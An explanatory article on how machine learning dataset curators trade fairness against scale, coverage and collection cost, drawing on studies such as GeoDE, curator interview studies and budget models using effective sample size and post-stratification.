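# Trade-offs between dataset fairness and scale, coverage and collection cost

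## Dataset fairness and the goals it competes with

A machine learning dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs, recordings or passages of text, that developers use to teach a model a task or test how well it performs. Curators, the people who plan, collect, label, clean and maintain a dataset, usually want it to be large, varied, affordable and fair to the people it concerns, but they often cannot achieve all four at once.

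ImageNet, a standard collection copied from the web, holds 14.2 million images, most of them from North America and Western Europe. For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) instead paid more than 4,500 people in six world regions to photograph everyday objects. The resulting 61,940 images cover the regions about equally and come with the photographers' permission. Each image cost $1.08, not counting the researchers' time. At that price, a collection as large as ImageNet would cost about $15 million.

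### Three dimensions of fairness

*A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with curators to divide dataset fairness into three dimensions. Fairness of composition is how well the data represent the people, places, languages and views that matter for the dataset's purpose. Fairness of process is how the curator treated people while making the dataset: whether those in the pictures or recordings consented, and whether workers received fair pay and credit. Fairness of release is whether the curator documents the finished dataset and makes it available to others.

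The three can conflict even in a small project. Suppose a curator wants 1,000 portraits of adults in a town of 50,000, to check whether face-detection software works for everyone there. One minority community has 500 members, or 1% of the town. A proportional sample would include only ten of them, too few to reveal a fault, so the curator aims for 100. The dataset would then include one in five members of the community but about one in 55 of the other residents, so each member of the community would face eleven times the privacy risk.

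The curator then asks for consent, and 60 members of the community agree. Taking the missing 40 portraits from social media would restore the dataset's composition, but the collection process would be unfair because those people had not consented. Of the 60 who agreed, only 25 will let the curator publish their portraits. To release the dataset openly, the curator would have to either break a promise to the other 35 or cut the group to 25.

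Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, faced the same conflicts when they built CelebSET, a test of commercial face-analysis software. They chose 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of skin tone (darker or lighter) and gender (male or female). In the labelled source collection, 81.8% of the images showed White people and 7.2% showed Black people, so drawing equally from each group used a much larger share of the available pictures of Black celebrities. The researchers also could not realistically reach the celebrities to ask for consent.

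The dimensions do not have to conflict. Ramaswamy and colleagues paid their contributors, obtained permission, balanced the regions and released the dataset to the public, but they gave up size.

### Scale, coverage, balance and representativeness

Scale is the number of examples in a dataset. The other three terms describe how those examples divide among groups, which may be groups of people, places, languages or conditions such as lighting.

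Coverage means that every group has at least a minimum number of usable examples, regardless of how many the other groups have. The minimum depends on the task. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) mentions a rule of thumb of about 30, and another of 20 to 50 for each minority group. Balance means equal counts. A common test is whether the smallest group's count divided by the largest group's reaches some threshold. In one of the paper's examples, a dataset describes 1,000 men and women in total, with fewer women than men. A balance threshold of 0.8 requires at least 445 women, while a coverage threshold of 100 requires only 100. Representativeness means that each group's share of the dataset matches its share of the population the dataset stands for.

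The table below gives counts for four invented datasets of 1,200 voice recordings each. The recordings come from a country where 80% of people speak language A, 15% speak B and 5% speak C. Coverage here requires at least 50 recordings in each language.

| How the curator collected | A | B | C | Coverage | Balance | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to speakers | 960 | 180 | 60 | yes | no | yes |
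| Equal quotas | 400 | 400 | 400 | yes | yes | no |
| Whoever volunteered | 1,000 | 60 | 140 | yes | no | no |
| Whatever was online | 1,130 | 60 | 10 | no | no | no |

No dataset could be both balanced and representative here, because the language groups differ in size. The proportional dataset has coverage but isn't balanced. Equal quotas balance the dataset but make it unrepresentative, because a third of the recordings then come from speakers of C, who are a twentieth of the population.

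A dataset can have both coverage and representativeness if it is large enough. To include *k* members of a group whose population share is *p*, a proportional sample needs about *k*/*p* examples. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) uses Californian census records in which 0.9% of people are Native American, so a proportional sample would need more than 3,300 people to include 30 Native Americans. The required size grows quickly when attributes are combined, since nine racial categories, two sexes and three age bands already make 54 groups, some of them tiny. A curator who cannot afford the larger sample must oversample the small groups and give up representativeness.

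Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measured how that choice affects a model. They trained models to predict Californians' incomes from samples of 31,306 people. Some samples matched the population's mix of age, sex and race, while others covered a wider range by favouring people with unusual combinations of characteristics. When tested on other Californians, models trained on the wider samples had about 5% higher prediction error, but their predictions depended less on whether a person was White or Native American, by both measures the researchers used. When the models were applied to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the wider sample gave the better model in 41 of the 50 places. A representative sample suits a curator who knows where the model will operate and cares most about its average error. The case for wider coverage is stronger when the model may be used elsewhere, or when its errors on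 small groups matter a great deal.

### Ways of collecting data

Web scraping is the automatic copying of material from websites, usually without asking the people who appear in it. The largest datasets depend on it because it saves money and time on each example. It also reproduces the web's gaps, since people in some regions upload far more pictures than people in others.

Curators of scraped image datasets often publish links instead of the pictures. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) describes how the curator downloads the images while building the dataset but releases only captions, web addresses and some technical details, so each user must fetch the images again. But links decay. When Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2025) tried to retrieve images from 2.1 billion such addresses in *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?*, about 60% still worked. Consent is also weak. Some pictures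 carry a licence that allows reuse, but *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) points out that for face images, the photographer typically chooses the licence, not the person in the photograph.

Crowdsourcing means collecting data or labels from many recruited contributors, paid or voluntary. The curator can request exactly what is missing, set quotas and ask permission at the start, but this takes money, time or both. Cahyawijaya and colleagues gathered pictures of Southeast Asian culture both by crowdsourcing and by filtering existing web collections. Crowdsourcing produced about 10,000 images in 85 days, and at least 89% of them were culturally relevant. Filtering took four days, and about 85% of the images it kept were relevant. The comparison somewhat favors scraping, because other teams had already done the crawling and the filter kept only about one image in a thousand.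 Crowdsourcing did not guarantee an even spread either, as far more pictures came from Indonesia and Singapore than from Myanmar, Laos or Cambodia.

A curator can also buy from a data vendor. Some vendors recruit and manage contributors to order, as Appen did for GeoDE, while others license existing material. OODA Loop's *Inside Big Tech’s underground race to buy AI training data* (2024) relays a Reuters interview in which the head of the photo-hosting site Photobucket described talks about licensing its 13 billion photos and videos, at 5 cents to $1 per photo, or $50,000 to $1 million for a million photos. The Decoder's *Tech giants are on a billion-dollar shopping spree for AI training data* lists the prices of another vendor, Defined.ai, as $1 to $2 per image, about what new images cost for GeoDE.

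Buying data saves the work of collecting it and gives the buyer the owner's permission. But the owner is not always the person who made the material, and the money may not reach the people who did. Quartz (2026) puts the price of Reddit's licence to Google at about $60 million a year, while individuals who pool their personal data through the start-up Vana typically receive a few dollars.

### Training data and evaluation data

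During training, a program repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers so that the model makes fewer errors on the training data. Developers then test the model, without changing it, on evaluation data, which are examples they kept out of training.

Training generally benefits from scale, but an evaluation set can be much smaller, provided that each group has enough examples for a reliable score. If a model classifies 80% of a group's images correctly, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points in a test on 30 images and about 2.5 points in a test on 1,000. A curator with little money can therefore do more for fairness with a small, careful test set than with a training set of the same size. Cahyawijaya and colleagues recommend, on similar grounds, using filtered web images for large training sets and crowdsourced images for demanding tests.

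Publishing an evaluation dataset lets outsiders check it, but also lets developers prepare for the test. Raji and colleagues drew CelebSET from a public collection, so any company being tested could train its software on the same pictures. They expected this to make the test obsolete.

Many experiments on these questions use image-text models, the best known of which is OpenAI's CLIP. These models are trained on captioned web images to give each picture a numerical code that is similar to its own caption's code and different from those of other captions. To test a model without further training, researchers write each possible label as a short phrase, such as "a photo of a stove", and take the phrase whose code is closest to the picture's as the model's answer.

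Ramaswamy and colleagues tested CLIP on GeoDE and found that it recognised 85.8% of the objects in images from Europe and 78.7% in images from Africa. Such a gap between groups is called a performance disparity. The gap was far wider for some objects. CLIP identified 95% of stoves in the Americas and 67% in East Asia. An average over all regions would have hidden both gaps.

### When a conflict is a real trade-off

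Even if two goals conflict in principle, a curator may not have to choose between them yet. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The trade-off frontier is the set of feasible options that no other feasible option dominates. On the frontier, any gain on one goal requires a loss on another. A curator whose current option is off the frontier can improve on at least one goal without doing worse on any other.

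The idea comes from economics and is named after Vilfredo Pareto. Researchers already apply it to fairness in models. *FairPOT* (2025), for instance, compares a new method with existing ones by plotting accuracy against disparity between groups and discarding every dominated result.

Suppose a curator has $10,000 to build an image dataset. Checking and labelling a scraped image costs 10 cents, and all the scraped images come from rich countries. A commissioned image from a poorer country costs $1. The curator wants as many different images as possible, and as many as possible from poorer countries.

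| Option | Scraped images | Commissioned images | Total | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | yes |
| B | 75,000 | 2,500 | 77,500 | yes |
| C | 50,000 | 5,000 | 55,000 | yes |
| D | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | yes |
| E | 40,000 | 2,500 | 42,500 | no |

Between A and D, each additional commissioned image replaces ten scraped ones, a net loss of nine images. This is a real trade-off, and choosing where to stop takes more than arithmetic. In option E, the curator also paid to label 75,000 scraped images, but 35,000 of them were duplicates. Removing the duplicates before labelling would turn E into B, with 35,000 more distinct images for the same money and no loss to the poorer countries. E is therefore smaller than B because of the duplicates, not because of fairness.

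Improvements to a dataset sometimes involve trade-offs that aren't obvious. Cahyawijaya and colleagues used a program to remove duplicates from about 1.72 million filtered images, which left about 1.27 million. When they checked 50 of the program's most confident matches by hand, fewer than half were true duplicates. The program therefore probably discarded some distinct images, which reduced the dataset's scale or coverage.

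A larger budget pushes the frontier outwards, and so does a cheaper way of reaching photographers in poorer countries. The frontier's shape also depends on which goals the curator counts. In a hypothetical option F, the curator collects as many images as in E and spends the other $3,500 asking the owners of the scraped pictures for permission. On the two goals in the table, F is as wasteful as E. If fairness of process counts as a third goal, B no longer dominates F, because F has permissions that B lacks.

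## What curators say they gave up

Dataset papers rarely mention what curators left out, such as a language they dropped or a group they could not reach. Researchers learn about those decisions mainly by interviewing curators. Zhao and colleagues, who proposed the three dimensions of fairness, asked curators directly about trade-offs.

### Thirty interviews

Between November 2023 and March 2024, researchers interviewed 30 people for 45 to 60 minutes each. Every participant had built at least one dataset with fairness in mind, and participants defined fairness themselves. The researchers had contacted 204 people, of whom 95 did not reply, 51 declined and 28 did not qualify. Nineteen of the participants were in North America, eight in Europe and three elsewhere. Most worked at universities, and four in industry.

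The interviewers asked participants to describe a time when they had sacrificed something to make a dataset fairer, or sacrificed fairness for something else. Four researchers coded the first two transcripts independently and settled their differences before dividing up the rest.

Interviews like these can show that a conflict occurs and how curators understand it, but not how common it is. The interviewers asked for a trade-off story, so the many stories they collected are weak evidence of how many projects involve one. People who abandoned a fair dataset may have faced the worst conflicts, but they qualified only if they had finished another. The interviews also cannot show how large a trade-off is, because that would require comparing the dataset a curator built with the one they would have built otherwise.

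Relying on participants' memories is another difficulty. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on 22 interviews with people who test language models by trying to provoke harmful answers. The study used interviews because observation shows what people do but often not why. To discourage participants from idealising their past decisions, the interviewers based their questions on datasets and articles the participants had published. Zhao and colleagues promised anonymity and removed dataset names from the transcripts. That probably made participants franker, but nobody outside the team can check a story against the dataset it concerns.

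### Where fairness gave way

Several participants used coarser categories than they thought right. One considered the finest possible categories ideal but lacked the data and time to use them. Another sorted images into broad regions such as the United States and Asia, knowing that neither is uniform. A curator of medical data could not include non-binary patients as a group because the health system did not record them. These losses are hard to detect afterwards. If "Asia" is a single category, images from India and Japan alone can fill it, and the finished dataset will appear to cover the continent.

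Other curators left groups out. One wanted to include more languages but had training data only for Spanish and Arabic. Another wanted pictures from underrepresented countries but could collect them only where people were available to take them. Recruiting many people in very small regions cost more, and some of them would have needed smartphones first. More money or a cheaper way of collecting would have helped in both cases.

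One participant in industry described a conflict that money would not have settled. Some of this participant's clients saw no reason to improve a model for people it served badly, and asked why they should care about the last 1% of customers if the other 99% were fine. The percentages were illustrative, but the reasoning is flawed whatever the true figure, because people whom a product serves badly are less likely to become customers. A count of existing customers therefore understates how many people the fault affects.

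Curators who hired data vendors could reach contributors more easily but sometimes gave up the ability to check how workers were treated. One participant believed a vendor had adjusted pay fairly between countries but could not check because the amounts were confidential. Another found that a vendor's platform prevented workers from giving feedback directly.

### Where size, time and money gave way

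Two participants focused on small evaluation datasets instead of large training sets. One of them doubted that people would train models on a fair dataset unless it was very large. A small test set suits a limited budget, and a good one can reveal that a model fails for some group. But it doesn't change the training data, so someone else must find the data to correct the failure.

Another participant spent two years downloading material by hand because the source did not allow scraping and had no interface for automatic downloads. This made the collection legally compliant, but the people whose material was on the site had not necessarily consented to it.

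The only price among the reported trade-offs comes from a curator who needed medical experts to label radiology data and had difficulty finding them even when offering $75 or $100 an hour. If an expert needed five minutes for each scan, $100 an hour would come to more than $8 a label, nearly eight times the cost of a whole GeoDE image. A budget that lists only the cost of each label would not show that too few suitable people would take the work at that rate.

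Some curators gave up annotator agreement as proof of their data's quality. When several annotators label the same example, curators usually keep the majority's answer and report how often the annotators agreed. Suppose five people judge whether a comment is offensive, and the only two who say yes belong to the group it mocks. The majority label will be "not offensive", and the dataset will lose the opinion of the people best placed to judge. One participant therefore kept each annotator's answer, though reviewers may see low agreement as a sign of poor data and reject the paper.

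### Conflicts between kinds of fairness

Making a dataset more diverse in one respect can also make it less diverse in another when some combinations of attributes are scarce. One participant argued that a dataset could not be fully diverse by race, geography and time of day at once: "Once you clamp on one, the other one goes away." This is too strong as a general rule, because a curator with enough pictures of every combination can balance all three.

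Suppose a curator wants 1,000 portraits, half from each of two countries and half from each of two ethnic groups, but can find only 50 usable portraits of the second group in the first country. The curator can still meet both targets by taking 450 portraits of the first group and 50 of the second from the first country, and the reverse from the second country. But each group then comes mostly from one country, so a model may learn to treat a country's scenery as a sign of ethnicity. Three of the participants worried about accidental associations of this sort. Taking 50 portraits for each of the four combinations of country and group would remove this association, but would shrink the dataset to 200 portraits.

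Checking for diversity can conflict with privacy. A curator who wants annotators from many backgrounds has to know their backgrounds, and one participant pointed out that some countries may forbid employers from asking.

Legal concerns limited what some participants could collect or publish. One worked on a clinical dataset, then learned that French privacy law did not allow its publication. Others collected only images with permissive licences, or stored web addresses instead of pictures to avoid violating copyright. One of them later had to deal with broken links. Replacing a lost picture means finding another that preserves the dataset's variety. This is hardest for the groups that were difficult to find in the first place, so the dataset can become less varied over time.

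Large companies face a related conflict over documentation, because fully documenting their data also helps anyone who wants to sue over it. Mozilla and the research group EleutherAI brought together 30 scholars and practitioners in 2024 to discuss openly licensed training data. Their report, *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025), lists lawsuits among the reasons companies have become less willing to disclose their sources.

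### The makers of widely used datasets

These interviewees had all tried to build fair datasets, so they may have noticed conflicts that other curators would overlook. Orr and Crawford (2024), in *The social construction of datasets*, instead started from the most cited datasets of the time and interviewed 18 of the creators between July and September 2022. The datasets included LAION-5B, a collection of billions of links to captioned web images, and C4, a large body of filtered web text. About two-thirds of the interviews were with people in the United States.

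These creators described many of the same conflicts. The clearest example is a dataset of people assembling IKEA furniture. Its creator wanted equal numbers of men and women but was short of time and money and did not want to discard existing recordings, so the finished dataset contained too many men. The team could have released every recording and marked a balanced subset for testing. This would have cost almost nothing, which is less than recording more women would have cost.

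Curators of the largest datasets could not look at everything in them. A creator of C4 said that a dataset eventually becomes "too large to audit", especially by hand. A participant in the fair-dataset interviews said that a curator with a billion pictures of faces has no way to identify everyone and ask for their consent. Scale therefore makes some kinds of fairness harder even when money is plentiful, because the work of checking examples and asking for consent grows with the dataset.

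C4's creators also saved effort by removing pornography with a public list of obscene words. They did not want to impose their own definition of obscenity. The filter disproportionately removed text by and for minorities, including health information for LGBTQ+ people, and one creator later called it "boneheaded". A participant in the later interviews had seen quality filters remove African-American and Hispanic-American varieties of English in the same way.

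The two groups differed more in their priorities than in the conflicts they met. Curators of fair datasets tended to describe scale as something the field demanded of them. Many of Orr and Crawford's interviewees wanted scale for its own sake and expected a large quantity of good data to outweigh the bad. The creator of a dataset of Amazon reviews began by asking how big a collection could be. They called consent and privacy real concerns but admitted they had given them little thought, and said the project might never have happened if they had. This curator hardly experienced a trade-off, although the people who wrote the reviews might have seen one.

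This agreement is useful evidence, but the studies are not fully independent. Zhao and colleagues took their first list of themes from earlier research, and they cite a companion paper, *Building better datasets*, in which Orr and Crawford (2024) turned interviews with 18 creators into seven recommendations. Both studies also provide little evidence about how companies build their private training sets, because Orr and Crawford found private-sector employees generally reluctant to talk and Zhao and colleagues interviewed few of them.

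*Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) is a later, narrower study based on interviews with 29 people at 14 organisations in the United States. The researchers asked specialists in responsible AI whether synthetic data, which is generated by a program rather than collected, could ease problems of privacy, consent and fairness or would create new trade-offs. Participants in the earlier fair-dataset interviews were sceptical of synthetic data. One argued that synthetic examples might fill some gaps but would still follow the same underlying distribution as the real data.

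*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) includes ten interviews, held in November and December 2025, with people who had worked on annotation projects. The interviews were in English and the paper describes its analysis as centred on the United States, so it does little to correct the shortage of interviews with curators from poorer countries, who may face different conflicts. A curator in an underrepresented region may find local photographers easily but struggle to pay for storage or legal advice.

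### What dataset papers record

Published papers offer a larger sample than interviews, and their authors wrote them before anyone asked about trade-offs. In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021) analysed 114 publications about 113 computer vision datasets from 1994 to 2020. They chose 13 datasets because each had more than 4,000 citations, and sampled another 100 from a list of 487. For each dataset, they recorded how its authors had made it and the language those authors used to praise it.

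The researchers concluded that dataset creators valued efficiency over care. Efficiency meant saving time and money, while care meant working slowly and thoughtfully, respecting the wishes of the people in the data and paying annotators fairly. One team advertised that its labels had cost less than $250 in total. Only five of the 100 datasets that contained people came with any mention of an ethics review.

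The clearest example is a dataset of faces before and after plastic surgery. Its curators said privacy concerns made such pictures extremely difficult to obtain, so they gave up consent and took them from the web.

The researchers also found that dataset authors valued universality over context. They preferred large, varied datasets that would supposedly work anywhere, rather than datasets designed for a particular place or use. By variety they usually meant different lighting, camera angles or objects. Authors gave some information about the social or demographic mix for 41 of the 100 datasets containing people, and they rarely discussed which countries pictures of objects came from. A general dataset saves each user the cost of building a new one, but users cannot tell from it where a model is likely to fail.

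Like GeoDE, the Child Affective Facial Expression set (CAFE), one of the 113 datasets, combined several kinds of fairness. It contains photographs of children from several racial and ethnic groups, and its makers obtained the parents' consent and passed an ethics review. It was also the only dataset in the sample that its makers had placed in an institutional repository, which makes it more likely to remain available. The trade-off was slower work in a studio, where pictures are less varied than those from everyday life. Scheuerman and colleagues suggest that CAFE's makers could also have paid the children and the annotators.

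The weakness of this method is that much of it relies on what publications leave out. Human annotators worked on the datasets in 63 of the 114 publications, but only four publications reported whether the annotators were paid. The rest may still have been paid, since in 23 cases the annotators came from outside companies or platforms, mostly Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for money. The figure of four is therefore good evidence of poor reporting but weak evidence of poor treatment. The researchers also expect that computer vision specialists might describe their own values differently. Scheuerman is a joint first author of the later interview study too, so its similar conclusions partly reflect the same person's judgement.

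Later dataset papers discuss limitations and social concerns more. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, opened a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) examined 232 dataset papers from the track's first three years. About 65% described limits on where the data could be applied, compared with 8% of papers in data journals, and 58% discussed social concerns, compared with 12% in data journals.

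Even so, documents from this track can be incomplete and hard to judge. In *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (2024), Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues assessed the documentation of 25 randomly chosen datasets from the track against 19 criteria, taken largely from archival practice. Six datasets had no structured document describing the data. For the other 19 datasets, some curators had altered a standard template and left out essential details.

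The reviewers also disagreed with one another, for example over whether a routine statement about possible harms counted as a discussion of ethics. Disagreements fell from 32% of ratings in the training round to 7% in the last round, after the team revised its instructions several times. Bhardwaj and colleagues could not tell whether the instructions had improved or the reviewers had grown used to them.

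That study tested documentation, so it cannot show what the curators sacrificed, but it does compare how archivists and machine learning researchers treat scale. Archivists select what to keep, partly to limit the cost of storage and make material easier to find, while machine learning researchers often present a dataset's size as an achievement. The pressure to collect as much as possible comes partly from the field's customs, as well as from any benefit that more data bring to a model.

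### Careers and funding

People interviewed by Zhao and colleagues often blamed that custom on how researchers earn recognition. One described data as a "second-class citizen" in machine learning research. Building a fair dataset takes longer than scraping one, and a researcher may receive less credit for it than for a new model. The older dataset papers fit this account, since 97 of the 114 also contained a new method and only 15 dealt entirely with a dataset.

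Funding is also a problem. One participant found it hard to persuade anyone to spend thousands on a collection of recordings. Another said that no university or company wanted to pay for maintenance every year. A curator can therefore have money to create a dataset but none to replace lost images.

Pressure to publish can also discourage candour. The creators in Orr and Crawford's study worked to conference deadlines and feared that rivals would publish a similar dataset first. One complained that reviewers copied a paper's stated limitations into their reasons for rejecting it. Yet most of the NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2023 described limits on their data, so admitting limits did not rule out acceptance there. The count covers only accepted papers, so it cannot show whether candid authors were rejected more often.

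The NeurIPS track gives curators a prestigious place to publish. According to *Croissant Baker* (2026), it accepted 497 papers in 2025, 426 of them with a machine-readable description of the data, but 72 listed no public address for a dataset. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) traces how the track's documentation rules have tightened and finds that they still mainly cover descriptive details. A curator can supply a dataset's size, format and licence without mentioning who refused to take part or what the annotators earned.

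Zhao and colleagues address most of their recommendations to institutions, because individual curators can do little about funding or law. Some of the recommendations could reduce the conflicts. Shared legal guidance would spare curators the cost of consulting a lawyer, which one participant had done, and partnerships with local organisations could make it easier to find photographers in underrepresented regions.

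Other recommendations improve fairness but have drawbacks. Paying annotators at least the local minimum wage makes labeling more expensive wherever they currently earn less. Keeping spare images to replace broken links means collecting more than the dataset needs. Requiring users to register before downloading makes misuse easier for the curator to trace, but it also makes the release less open.

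The researchers also want curators to report both the data they would ideally have collected and the data they collected. This would take little work and would help with the main weakness of interviews. If a curator planned to cover 12 languages, managed two and published the price quotes for the other ten, readers would know what the missing coverage would have cost.

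## Mathematical models of a fixed collection budget

Mathematical models can quantify the trade-offs that curators described, at least for a simplified project. In these models, a curator with a fixed budget must decide how much data to buy from each of several sources, which differ in price and mix of groups.

In *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources*, Harding, Singh and Kandasamy (2026) solved a version of the problem in which the planner can choose a source but not the individual people in it. A clinic, for example, may find out which group a patient belongs to only after paying for the measurement. The older theory of stratified sampling covers the easier case in which the planner draws directly from each group.

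### Effective sample size

A sample whose mix differs from the target population usually gives a less precise estimate of the population's average than a representative sample of the same size. Effective sample size measures the loss. It is the number of perfectly representative examples that would give the same precision as the sample collected. If *n* is the number of examples, *q* is a group's share of the target population and *p* is its share of the collected data, then

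effective sample size = *n* ÷ (the sum over all groups of *q*²/*p*)

If the collected shares match the target shares, the sum is 1 and the effective size is *n*. Any mismatch makes the sum larger.

Oversampling a small group reduces the effective size only slightly. In the town from the earlier example, a minority community is 1% of the population. If it supplies 100 of the 1,000 portraits instead of ten, the sum is 0.01²/0.1 + 0.99²/0.9, or about 1.09, and the effective size is 917. The tenfold increase in the community's sample therefore reduces the effective size for the whole-town estimate by about 8%. Undersampling a large group reduces the effective size much more. If half the town supplied only ten of the 1,000 portraits, the effective size would be about 40.

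### The clinic example

Harding and colleagues illustrate their method with a planner who has $1,000 to estimate the average body mass index (BMI) of adults in a state. A quarter of the adults are physically active. An urban clinic charges $1 per measurement, but 80% of its patients are active. A rural clinic charges $2, and 25% of its patients are active, the same share as in the state. Patients don't report whether they are active until after they are measured.

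Spending the whole budget at the urban clinic buys 1,000 measurements, but only about 200 of them come from inactive people, who are three-quarters of the population. Spending it all at the rural clinic buys 500 measurements, with active and inactive people in the same proportions as the population. The best plan is to buy 152 urban and 424 rural measurements, which gives about 228 active and 348 inactive people. By the formula above, the effective size is about 346 for the all-urban plan, 500 for the all-rural plan and 529 for the best plan. The best plan has a larger effective size than the all-rural plan, even though 40% of its sample is active compared with 25% of the population, because the cheaper urban measurements add more information than the mismatch removes.

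Active people are overrepresented among the 576 measurements, so a plain average would underestimate the state's average BMI. If active people have an average BMI of 24 and inactive people 29, the true average for the state is 27.75, but the plain average of the sample would be about 27.0. The planner can correct this with post-stratification, which averages the measurements within each group and weights each average by the group's share of the state's population: 0.25 × 24 + 0.75 × 29 = 27.75. This removes the systematic error, though some random error remains.

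Harding and colleagues proved that this combination is essentially the best possible. Let *E* be the largest effective size the budget can buy, and let σ² be the upper limit on how much the outcome varies within a group. Their lower bound applies to every sampling plan and every way of calculating the average:

worst-case squared error ≥ σ²/*E* − a small term

Their upper bound applies to the plan with the largest effective size, followed by post-stratification:

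squared error ≤ σ²/*E* + a small term

Both small terms shrink faster than one divided by the budget, so the bounds converge as the budget grows. If BMI has a standard deviation of 5 within each group, the best plan has a typical error of 5/√529, or about 0.22 points.

The proof requires each group's average to lie within a finite range. Without this limit, no method can guarantee anything, because a sample may by chance include nobody from a group whose average could be any number.

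### The price of different fairness goals

Effective sample size measures how well a sample estimates the average for the whole population. A curator who wants a reliable result for each group would divide the money differently. The table below adds two such plans. The effective sizes, the last two rows' head counts and the extra costs were calculated from the formula, not published by Harding and colleagues. The final column gives the budget each plan would need to reach an effective size of 529.

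| Plan | Urban | Rural | Active | Inactive | Effective size | Budget for 529 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All urban | 1,000 | 0 | 800 | 200 | 346 | $1,530 |
| All rural | 0 | 500 | 125 | 375 | 500 | $1,059 |
| Largest effective size | 152 | 424 | 228 | 348 | 529 | $1,000 |
| Largest count for the smaller group | 294 | 353 | 323 | 324 | 518 | $1,023 |
| Smallest sum of the groups' squared errors | 600 | 200 | 530 | 270 | 454 | $1,165 |

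The plan that makes the sample's smaller group as large as possible has about 323 people in each group. Compared with the plan that is best for the state's average, it increases the active group by 42% and reduces the effective size by only 2%. An extra $23 would make up the loss in effective size.

A curator could instead minimise the sum of the two groups' squared errors. Harding and colleagues also analyse this goal, and show that it amounts to planning for a population in which all groups are the same size. Here it sacrifices much more accuracy across the population, because the sample ends up with far more active people than inactive ones. Moving a dollar from the rural clinic to the urban one adds 0.675 active people on average and removes 0.175 inactive people. This ratio is almost four to one, so moving money keeps reducing the sum until the sample has 530 active people and 270 inactive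 ones. Inactive people, who make up three-quarters of the state's population, then have the less reliable estimate.

Both goals are reasonable definitions of fairness to groups, but one costs $23 and the other $165, so a curator who reports the cost of fairness needs to say which definition they used.

The small loss in effective size from equalizing the groups also depends on where the minority is cheap to reach. If the clinics swapped prices, the rural clinic would provide a perfectly matched sample at $1 per person, and spending the whole budget there would give an effective size of 1,000 with 250 active people. Equal groups would require 312 or 313 urban and 375 rural measurements. The active group would grow to about 344, but the effective size would fall to 550, a loss of 45% compared with 2% under the original prices.

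Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, study the same kind of choice for a trained model. In their invented example, a curator has a budget of 1,000 to label satellite images from four countries for a model that detects deforestation. An image costs 2 in country 3 and 1 elsewhere. The model's score in a country is the square root of the number of useful images. A local image counts as 1 useful image, except in country 2, where it counts as 0.5. An image from another country counts as 0.3, since models can learn about one group from another's data.

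| Plan | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of images | 19.5 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| Equal scores | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Highest average score | 25.5 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 21.4 |

Under these formulas, the plan with the highest average score buys 500 images from each of countries 1 and 4 and none from the other two. Country 2 still scores higher than it would with equal numbers from every country, because its own images improve the model so little, but country 3 scores lower. Equal scores require about 467 images from country 2 and 133 from each of the others. The example shows that coverage, equal performance and average performance can require very different datasets, but the size of the differences depends on numbers the researchers made up.

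### Known shares and interchangeable sources

The clinic calculation assumes that the planner knows each group's share of the target population and of each source. Census offices count people by age and region, but a curator may have no reliable count of people by dialect or skin tone. Harding and colleagues calculate that if the estimated shares are within a relative error of ε, their method's performance worsens by a factor of at most about 1 + 6ε, so a 5% error would make it up to about 30% worse.

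That limit is plausible for the choice of how many people to measure, but a wrong target share also biases the final weighted average, and collecting more data will not remove that bias. If the planner believes that 30% of adults are active when the true figure is 25%, the BMI estimate in the example above will be 0.25 points too low, which is more than the typical random error of 0.22 points.

*Learning Distributions from Multiple Data Providers* (2026) covers a case in which the planner lacks this information. Each provider gives access to only part of a population, and the learner must work out the relative sizes of the parts from the data before combining them. A curator merging collections from several websites or hospitals may be more like this learner than like the planner with the clinics.

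The other main assumption is that outcomes depend on a person's group but not on the source. Active patients at the urban clinic, for example, must have the same distribution of BMI as active patients at the rural one. Suppose instead that, at each activity level, rural patients have the same average BMI as people in the state as a whole, but urban patients average one point lower. The plan with the largest effective size would then underestimate the state's average BMI by about 0.2 points. The plan that minimises the sum of the groups' errors would underestimate it by almost 0.6 points, because it relies more heavily on urban patients.

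Even a small difference between sources can cancel the benefit of mixing them. The best plan's advantage over the all-rural plan is only 6% of the effective size. With a standard deviation of 5, that advantage disappears once urban patients differ by about a quarter of a BMI point.

The same problem arises when a curator mixes scraped and commissioned pictures. A scraped photograph of a kitchen in Lagos may come from a hotel's website, while a commissioned one shows the photographer's home. Both would count as Nigerian images, but a model would learn different things from them. Harding and colleagues consider their assumption reasonable if the groups are informative enough, which requires dividing people into narrow groups. Narrower groups make the sources more interchangeable but leave fewer examples in each group, and several of the interviewed curators could not divide people that narrowly.

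### Which gaps more data can close

Harding and colleagues extend their method from averages to trained models by giving each training example a weight of *q*/*p*, so that underrepresented groups count for more. They prove that effective sample size limits a model's error here too, but their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor that grows with the number of groups and with the rarity of the smallest one. For 20 equal groups the factor is 20, even before constants and logarithms. They think a better proof would remove the gap.

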